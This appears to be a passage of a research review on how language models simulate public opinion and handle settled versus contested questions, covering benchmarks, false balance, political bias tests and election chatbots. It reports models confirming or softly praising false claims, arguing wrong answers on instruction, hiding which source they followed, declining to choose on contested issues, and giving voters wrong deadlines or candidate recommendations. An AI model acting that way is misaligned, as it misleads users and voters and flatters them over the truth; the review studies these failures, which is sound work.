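| | Humans choosing option 1 | Model choosing option 1 | Total variation distance |
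|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Second group | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Whole population | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The distance for the first group is ½ × (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6, and the distance for the second group is the same. The two errors cancel out for the population as a whole.

The mistake would show up in the total if the mix of people changed. If the first group made up 70% of the voters in an election, the true share for option 1 would be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. The model would predict 38%, and therefore the wrong winner.

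Milder versions of this error occur in real simulations. Jang and colleagues could compare Democrats with Republicans on 25 questions in both the Pew data and the simulation. Ordinary silicon sampling got the direction of the gap right on only 64% of them, and varying the prompts raised this to 76%. *Demographic Pluralism* checked groups against individual survey records where these existed. Its average Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.21 for whole countries and 0.27 for the groups within them. Part of that difference may be noise from groups with few respondents.

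Religious groups seem particularly hard to simulate. When Hu and colleagues asked models for the answers of people with a given level of religious practice instead of the general population, scores fell by 9.9 points on average, compared with 1.2 when they specified gender. They had chosen questions on which groups differ most, so the drop would probably be smaller on typical questions. Still, a hospital that simulated its religious patients' views on ventilators would be using the models where they are weakest, and should check the results for those groups separately.

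### When matching people is the wrong aim

SimBench includes general-knowledge questions, for which a model should match the spread of people's answers, including the wrong ones. A model that answered every question correctly would lose marks. This makes sense for a simulation, because a researcher studying what the public knows needs it to reproduce people's mistakes.

Ignorance is often hard for models to simulate. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated answers with a real survey of residents and found that one model predicted 4% would know nothing about a particular topic, when the real figure was 56%. A survey designer relying on the simulation might have written detailed questions that most people couldn't answer.

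A person who asks a chatbot about the same topic wants the knowledge that the simulated residents should not have had. Likewise, a chatbot should always answer "no" when someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, because the share of people who believe a claim is not the probability that it is true.

A health agency planning a vaccination campaign might still need that share. Wu, Chen and colleagues cite vaccination messages as a task that depends on how attitudes vary, even though the medical evidence is clear. Developers should therefore be wary of training a general chatbot to match survey answers on every question. It would be safer for the chatbot to do so only when users ask for a simulation or an estimate of opinion.

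### New questions and changing opinions

Most of these comparisons use previously published surveys, so a model's training data may describe the results. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their poll came out in March 2023, and GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October 2023. They think the data is unlikely to include the detailed figures for each group, but they cannot rule it out.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* avoids much of this problem by registering its tests in advance and using questions new to the 2026 wave of a survey, though ten of them had appeared in 2024. For most questions, a statistical test rejected the idea that the simulated and real answers came from the same distribution. The best model passed on only two questions. With enough respondents, a test like this can detect even a small mismatch, so failing it doesn't show that a simulation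 is useless. The simulations were better at predicting which group would score higher than at predicting by how much, which may be enough for some pilot studies.

People's answers to the repeated questions barely changed from year to year, so shifting opinion does not explain the errors. Predicting answers to new questions may be harder. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) mentions an earlier system that filled in missing answers to existing questions well but did worse on questions nobody had asked before.

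Stable opinions also make it easy to overrate a simulation. Suppose a survey has 20 yes-or-no questions, and 60% of people said yes to each last year. This year 19 of the results are the same, but the share saying yes to the last question has fallen to 40%. A simulation that repeats last year's figures has a distance of 0.2 on that question and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.01. That average is almost perfect, even though the simulation missed the only change in the survey.

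A fairer test would check whether simulated answers change when people's answers do. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) describes such a test using annual surveys of cybersecurity staff from 2017 to 2025. It includes a model whose training data ends in 2021, to see whether its answers follow the later surveys, become less accurate, or stay the same. This approach would also suit local politics. A model trained on text from before San Francisco closed the Great Highway to make a park might reproduce what residents expected of the park, when a planner needs to know what they think after using it for two years.

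Simulation would save the most money on new questions and on populations that nobody has surveyed, but researchers have nothing to check it against in those cases. Jang and colleagues accept that nobody can verify the stated percentages for a new population in advance. A researcher could put the new question to a random sample of 200 people, which would usually measure the share answering yes to within about seven percentage points. If the simulation's error is larger than that, the small survey is the better estimate.

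## Tests of whether AI systems recognise the type of question

Some users say what kind of answer they want, such as a researcher who asks for simulated survey answers or a student who asks for one side's case for a debate. Many users only type a question, and the chatbot has to work out from the wording whether the question is settled or contested and what they want to know. Some researchers test this by asking a model to name the type of question. Others look for mistakes in ordinary replies, such as a settled fact presented as a dispute.

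### Sorting requests into eight categories

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different problem, which is that language models tend to give much the same reply whenever someone repeats a request. This is a fault when the request is for a joke but not when it is for arithmetic, so the paper sorts requests into eight categories according to what should change from one reply to the next.

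| Category | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing except the wording |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Which correct answer the model gives |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die. | The option |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
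| Problem with many solutions | Design a room for comfort and low energy use. | The solution or the method |
| Encyclopedia inquiry | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Plot, genre, tone and so on |
| Advice or opinions | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The views |

In their method, the model first picks a category for the request, then follows an instruction written for that category. If the question has one correct answer, the instruction allows small changes in wording but requires the answer to stay the same.

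In an earlier version of the paper, models following a general instruction to give different responses gave an average of about two different answers in five attempts at a question with one correct answer. With the tailored instruction, they consistently gave one answer. A developer who encourages variety without first sorting the questions may therefore get a model that invents alternatives to a correct answer.

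To check that the categories match what people notice, 22 annotators judged whether 105 pairs of responses differed in a meaningful way. Half of them used their own judgement and half saw the definition for the relevant category. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90. AI judges that used the definitions had a correlation of 0.93 with the people who used their own judgement. The correlation was 0.81 for a general measure of similarity in meaning and 0.67 for one based on shared vocabulary. (The paper's more detailed results give 0.78 and 0.63 for the general measures.)

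The researchers gave the AI judges the right category for each pair, so the figure of 0.93 does not measure whether models can sort questions. They tested sorting separately, on 344 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right category for 86%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 84% and GPT-4o for 82%. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, did much worse, at 56% and 46%. Vague categories don't seem to explain most of these errors, since two of the researchers labelled 200 prompts independently and disagreed on only 11.

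Some of the errors probably involve treating requests for an opinion as requests for any one of several verifiable answers. The test included 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, a collection of requests that have several good answers. In the earlier version of the paper, the majority vote of three commercial models put 32 of these prompts under "many correct answers" and 28 under "advice or opinions". In the revised version, people put 16 in the first category and 44 in the second. The totals don't show which prompts moved, and the researchers had also adjusted the categories between versions.

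Even perfect sorting would not ensure a suitable response, because the categories describe tasks and not the state of the evidence. "Do vaccines cause autism?" could count as a question with one correct answer or as an encyclopedia inquiry. If it were treated as an encyclopedia inquiry, the model would be instructed to offer different factual perspectives based on credible references. That would exclude the worst sources, but the model would still have to present several perspectives on a settled question. "Should the country introduce a carbon tax?" would presumably count as a request for an opinion, and the instruction for such requests does not tell the model to keep the settled facts the same in every view. The scheme also has no category for arguing one side or for reporting how opinions are distributed in a population.

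### Settled claims from sceptical or mistaken users

A model that can sort questions when asked might still treat a settled question as open when a user expresses doubt. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* tested three small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. It posed the same questions neutrally, with concern, with mild scepticism and with strong scepticism. The test produced 135,000 responses, and an AI judge's scores for false balance stayed near zero at every level of scepticism.

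The models did react in other ways. On climate change, Llama used phrases asserting the scientific consensus roughly three times as often with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one. Qwen asserted the consensus somewhat more often but in a softer tone, and Mistral barely changed.

Mistral's answers may have stayed steady mainly because the model barely detected the user's doubt, so the steadiness may not be a strength. A simple classifier could always distinguish a strongly sceptical prompt from a neutral one using Llama's or Qwen's internal activity, but it was right only 72% of the time using Mistral's.

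Longer conversations also revealed weaknesses that did not appear with single questions. Over five turns of growing pressure about climate change, Llama's average score for assertiveness barely changed, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its score for stating basic facts fell by 0.38 while its score for correcting myths rose by 0.50. Llama's rebuttals became more assertive when sceptical users repeated a myth about the climate, but slightly weaker when they repeated one about vaccines.

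People sometimes repeat false claims in passing while asking for something else. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers took false statements from an academic benchmark. They either asked the model directly whether a statement was true or included it in a request for help, such as a student asking for study resources or a professor asking for papers.

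Most of the models challenged the false statements less often when they appeared in requests for help than when users asked about them directly. Across all models and languages, models pushed back at all in 65.3% of replies to requests for help. A model might therefore be able to identify a claim as false but leave it unchallenged because the user has asked for reading suggestions. Models also pushed back less when users attributed the claim to a textbook than when they attributed it to a friend.

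When models did push back, they were often vague. In 29.4% of replies to requests for help, they mixed criticism of the statement with praise or confirmation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60.1%. Typically, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back explicitly refuted the statement. Phrases such as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification", and a Chinese one that translates as "highly controversial", make an error sound like one side of a live debate, a mild form of false balance. In an experiment with 300 people, only explicit refutation reliably corrected English and German speakers, although Chinese speakers responded differently.

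The researchers also tried starting each reply with "Wait a minute" and letting the model continue. The models then challenged false statements more often, and some did so in English as often as when asked directly. But they also sometimes challenged true statements.

These results are less reassuring than those on climate change, vaccines and evolution, perhaps because those three disputes are so well known. Their standard myths and rebuttals will have appeared many times in the models' training data. How often sunspots increase is just as settled, but nothing in the request marks the student's mistake about it as a claim to check.

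### Sources that disagree

Many chatbots now search for documents before they reply, and the documents may contradict one another. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure how often a reply takes a side without admitting this. An AI model splits the reply into separate claims and compares each claim with each document. The main score is

conflicting claims ÷ all claims,

where a conflicting claim is one that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. Lower scores are better.

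Suppose a chatbot finds four studies of whether closing a road hurt nearby shops, and two found that it did and two that it did not. "The closure hurt shops" is a conflicting claim, but "Studies disagree about whether the closure hurt shops" is not, because it is consistent with all four studies.

The researchers chose 100 questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They gave three models the conflicting pages and asked for a three-paragraph report on each question. Some prompts also told the model to be cautious and consider all perspectives, and others added detailed rules about hedging and naming sources.

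| Model | Conflicting claims, basic prompt | With a request for balance | With detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

About half of the claims took a side that some document contradicted, and the extra instructions made little difference. Overconfidence may be less common than this suggests. If a report states that one study found harm and another found none, the software may split that balanced sentence into two claims and count both as conflicting. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be why the detailed rules did not help more.

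A larger problem is that the score treats every document as equally reliable. Suppose a chatbot finds nine medical reviews that reject a link between vaccines and autism and one conspiracy website that asserts it. "Vaccines do not cause autism" then counts as a conflicting claim, and the chatbot would get a better score for writing that sources disagree. A second score accounts for the balance of documents and would penalise the claim by only 1/10, because one document in ten contradicts it. But hedging would improve that score too. Training a model on either score without weighing the sources would encourage false balance.

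A model may also fail to report a conflict between documents when told to. *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) tested a very small Qwen model, with 0.8 billion parameters, on pairs of documents that gave incompatible answers to a question. The prompt told the model to describe any disagreement before answering, but it did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 cases. For example, when one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, the model answered 1989 without mentioning 1996.

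The model's internal activity almost always showed which document it was following. Assefa and Cho also adjusted that activity in 109 cases where the model had ignored the instruction, and the model then acknowledged the conflict in 46. Developers might therefore be able to detect or reduce such hidden choices, but results from such a small model are weak evidence of how often commercial chatbots make them.

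The Pokémon question is settled even though the documents disagree, because the first game came out in 1996. A chatbot that can check the date should give it, and one that can't should report both dates. Treating a question as contested whenever documents disagree would repeat the behavioural criterion's mistake of treating it as contested whenever people disagree.

### Yes-or-no tests on opinion topics

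In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested six models on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. In each of the 160 prompts, a user stated a belief and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. Half of the prompts also told the model to focus on either reasons for the belief or reasons against it. Depending on the topic, model and settings, between 0% and 11% of the replies were balanced, usually 0%.

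The prompts told the models to answer yes or no, so a model could give a balanced reply only by ignoring the instruction. The result is therefore weaker evidence of extreme overconfidence than it seems, and the test doesn't measure how often the same models would set out several views if the user left the format open.

The wording of the questions is also a problem. One question was whether abortion is "totally justified". Someone who thinks it is justified only in some circumstances would answer no, and the study would count that answer as the view that abortion is unjustified.

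A yes-or-no format works better for settled questions, because it allows the correct answer. When asked whether a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees and told either to support or to challenge the user's belief, the models gave the answer favoured by the instruction 75% of the time. The instruction favoured the correct answer in half of the prompts, so a model that was always correct would have scored 50%. The models must therefore have answered incorrectly in at least half of the prompts that favoured the wrong answer. Some justified the wrong answer by appealing to triangles on curved surfaces.

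When the prompt stated the user's belief without asking for support or a challenge, the figure for triangles was 49%, so the belief alone made almost no difference. The users who asked for reasons on one side also asked whether the claim was true. Even if their request called for a steerable response, a good reply would mention curved surfaces, as requested, and still confirm that the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees.

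People who design tests can misclassify questions too. Adas and colleagues list the cause of climate change as an opinion topic, alongside abortion and freedom of speech. Under the epistemic criterion, it is a settled question. In their scheme, a model that always answered, correctly, that humans are the main cause would count as taking one side of an opinion topic.

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) used neutral wording and 107 debatable issues, but also made models choose between two positions. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue (38.6%), the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time. In those combinations, nearly all users who insist on a choice would get the same one, though the model might still have covered both sides in reply to an open question.

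Claude Opus 4 often declined to choose, including 83.3% of the time on gun control. It declined much less often when the prompt included arguments, even evenly balanced ones. Adding arguments does not make gun control less contested, so the model's caution seems to have depended more on the format of the prompt than on the type of question.

### OpenAI's political bias evaluation

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test that uses open-ended questions, because multiple-choice tests don't cover most of the ways people use ChatGPT. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral question is what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the strongly conservative one is why the country doesn't use its military against what the question describes as an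 invasion.

A GPT-5 model grades each reply from 0 to 1, where 0 is best. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user has not asked for one
- refusing to discuss a political question without a good reason

OpenAI's models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal questions had the largest effect. Bias scores reached 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, both older models, and were about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models. The most common faults were stating personal opinions, covering only one side and amplifying the user's slant, while the models rarely refused to answer. So the same model might give an Overton response to a calm question about the border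 and a one-sided reply to an angry one, although the issue is equally contested in both cases.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, for example, up to 1% of those could be biased.

The test is better at finding overconfidence than false balance. It counts one-sided coverage as a fault, but none of its five faults covers treating a settled fact as open, so a reply that politely set out two sides on whether vaccines cause autism might score well. The grader also has to judge which viewpoints are legitimate, and it may make the same mistakes as the models it grades because it comes from the same company. Developers who use a test like this should pair it with one on settled claims, such as the false statements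 in *Pushback in a Haystack*.

### Election chatbots

The NPR report by McQue found that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the report drew on a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and on NPR's own test of five.

In the nonprofit's October data, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors serious enough that someone relying on them might miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. In NPR's test, four of the five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pushed.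 OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

An answer that gives the wrong election deadline usually has the right form but incorrect content. The chatbot was right to give one date, because a range would not have helped, but it needed to check that date with the election office, especially since rules and deadlines can change between elections.

A list of recommended candidates can be the wrong form of response even if every fact in it is accurate. It becomes appropriate if the voter gives a criterion for judging the candidates. For example, if a voter writes that housing costs matter most and that the city should allow more building, the chatbot can give a steerable response by comparing the candidates' records on housing. Asking "Who should I vote for?" three times adds no criterion, so the third reply should not differ from the first.

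Factual errors can also spoil a fair comparison of candidates. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in. The question of who is on the ballot has a settled answer, and a guide that gets it wrong can't set out the voter's real options, even if it treats the candidates it lists evenly.

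Error rates differ a lot between tests. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) reported in September that nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. The tests used different questions and standards, so the later figure of 13.9% does not show that chatbots improved. Language may also matter. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) mentions significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions.

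Frequent chatbot errors do not necessarily leave voters less informed overall. UK AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* found little evidence of this effect in Britain, where about one in eight voters had used chatbots around an election. But the study measured knowledge of political issues, and someone who learns a lot about the issues from a chatbot can still miss the chance to vote if it gives them one wrong date.

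### Remedies for uncertain cases

Suppose a voter asks, "Should I vote by mail?" They may want to know whether they are eligible, which the law settles; whether their ballot will be safe, which depends on evidence; or whether voting by mail is more convenient than going to a polling place, which depends on the voter. A chatbot that is unsure how to respond could ask what they mean, label the parts of its answer, or say how well supported each view is.

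None of the tests described above compares replies with and without a clarifying question, so the case for asking rests mostly on reasoning like the earlier calculation of expected harm. There is some evidence that software could recognise when a question is ambiguous. Liu and colleagues tested their method on questions such as the population of a town, for which documents from different years give different figures. The method found 84% of the conflicts and raised no false alarms. However, a chatbot doesn't always need to ask about an ambiguity it finds. Most people who ask for a town's population want the latest figure, so the chatbot can give that figure with its year.

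In a labelled answer, the chatbot tells the voter which parts are fact and which are preference. It could write, "Your state lets you vote by mail, and your ballot must arrive by 8 p.m. on election day. Whether to skip the queue or hand in your ballot yourself is up to you." This takes no extra turn of conversation, and it suits a mixed question like the one about the carbon tax.

The evidence for labelling is indirect. Liu and colleagues found that current models can split a reply into separate claims fairly reliably, which is a necessary first step. *Pushback in a Haystack* suggests that labels on false claims should be blunt, at least in English and German.

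Choosing the right label is harder. The commercial models that Jain and colleagues tested miscategorised about one prompt in six, and parts of a question may be no easier to categorise than whole questions. A wrong label could also be worse than none. If a chatbot told a voter that the security of postal voting is a matter of personal preference, the voter might not look for the evidence that exists.

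Qualified answers, which state how well the evidence supports a claim, suit questions where the evidence is incomplete or the sources disagree, such as whether postal ballots are safe. This remedy has the most evidence behind it, but more of that evidence concerns whether models answer correctly than whether readers understand the answers. Experiments on readers had mixed results.

In the ConflictScore study, asking for balance barely changed the reports, but showing models specific conflicts worked better. Liu and colleagues gave four models search results for questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Each model chose an answer, then saw which of its claims the sources disagreed about and chose again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the prompt only encouraged it to pay attention to the evidence. The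 other three models gained 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points. On questions where the study's method had found conflicts, the second attempt corrected 37% to 74% of the wrong answers and made fewer than 4% of the right ones wrong.

One of the spoiled answers was about whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. According to the test's answer key, only importing and selling gum are illegal. The model first chose this answer, then changed it because several documents stated that chewing was illegal too. Counting documents is therefore a poor way to measure support if many of them repeat the same mistake. The researchers also tried having a model judge how trustworthy the documents were, but this raised accuracy only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

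A chatbot can use more than one of these remedies in one reply. For the question about voting by mail, it could look up the deadline and give it first, because every voter considering a postal ballot needs it and some may leave without replying. It could then summarise the evidence on safety in a sentence and ask whether the voter would like a comparison with voting in person.
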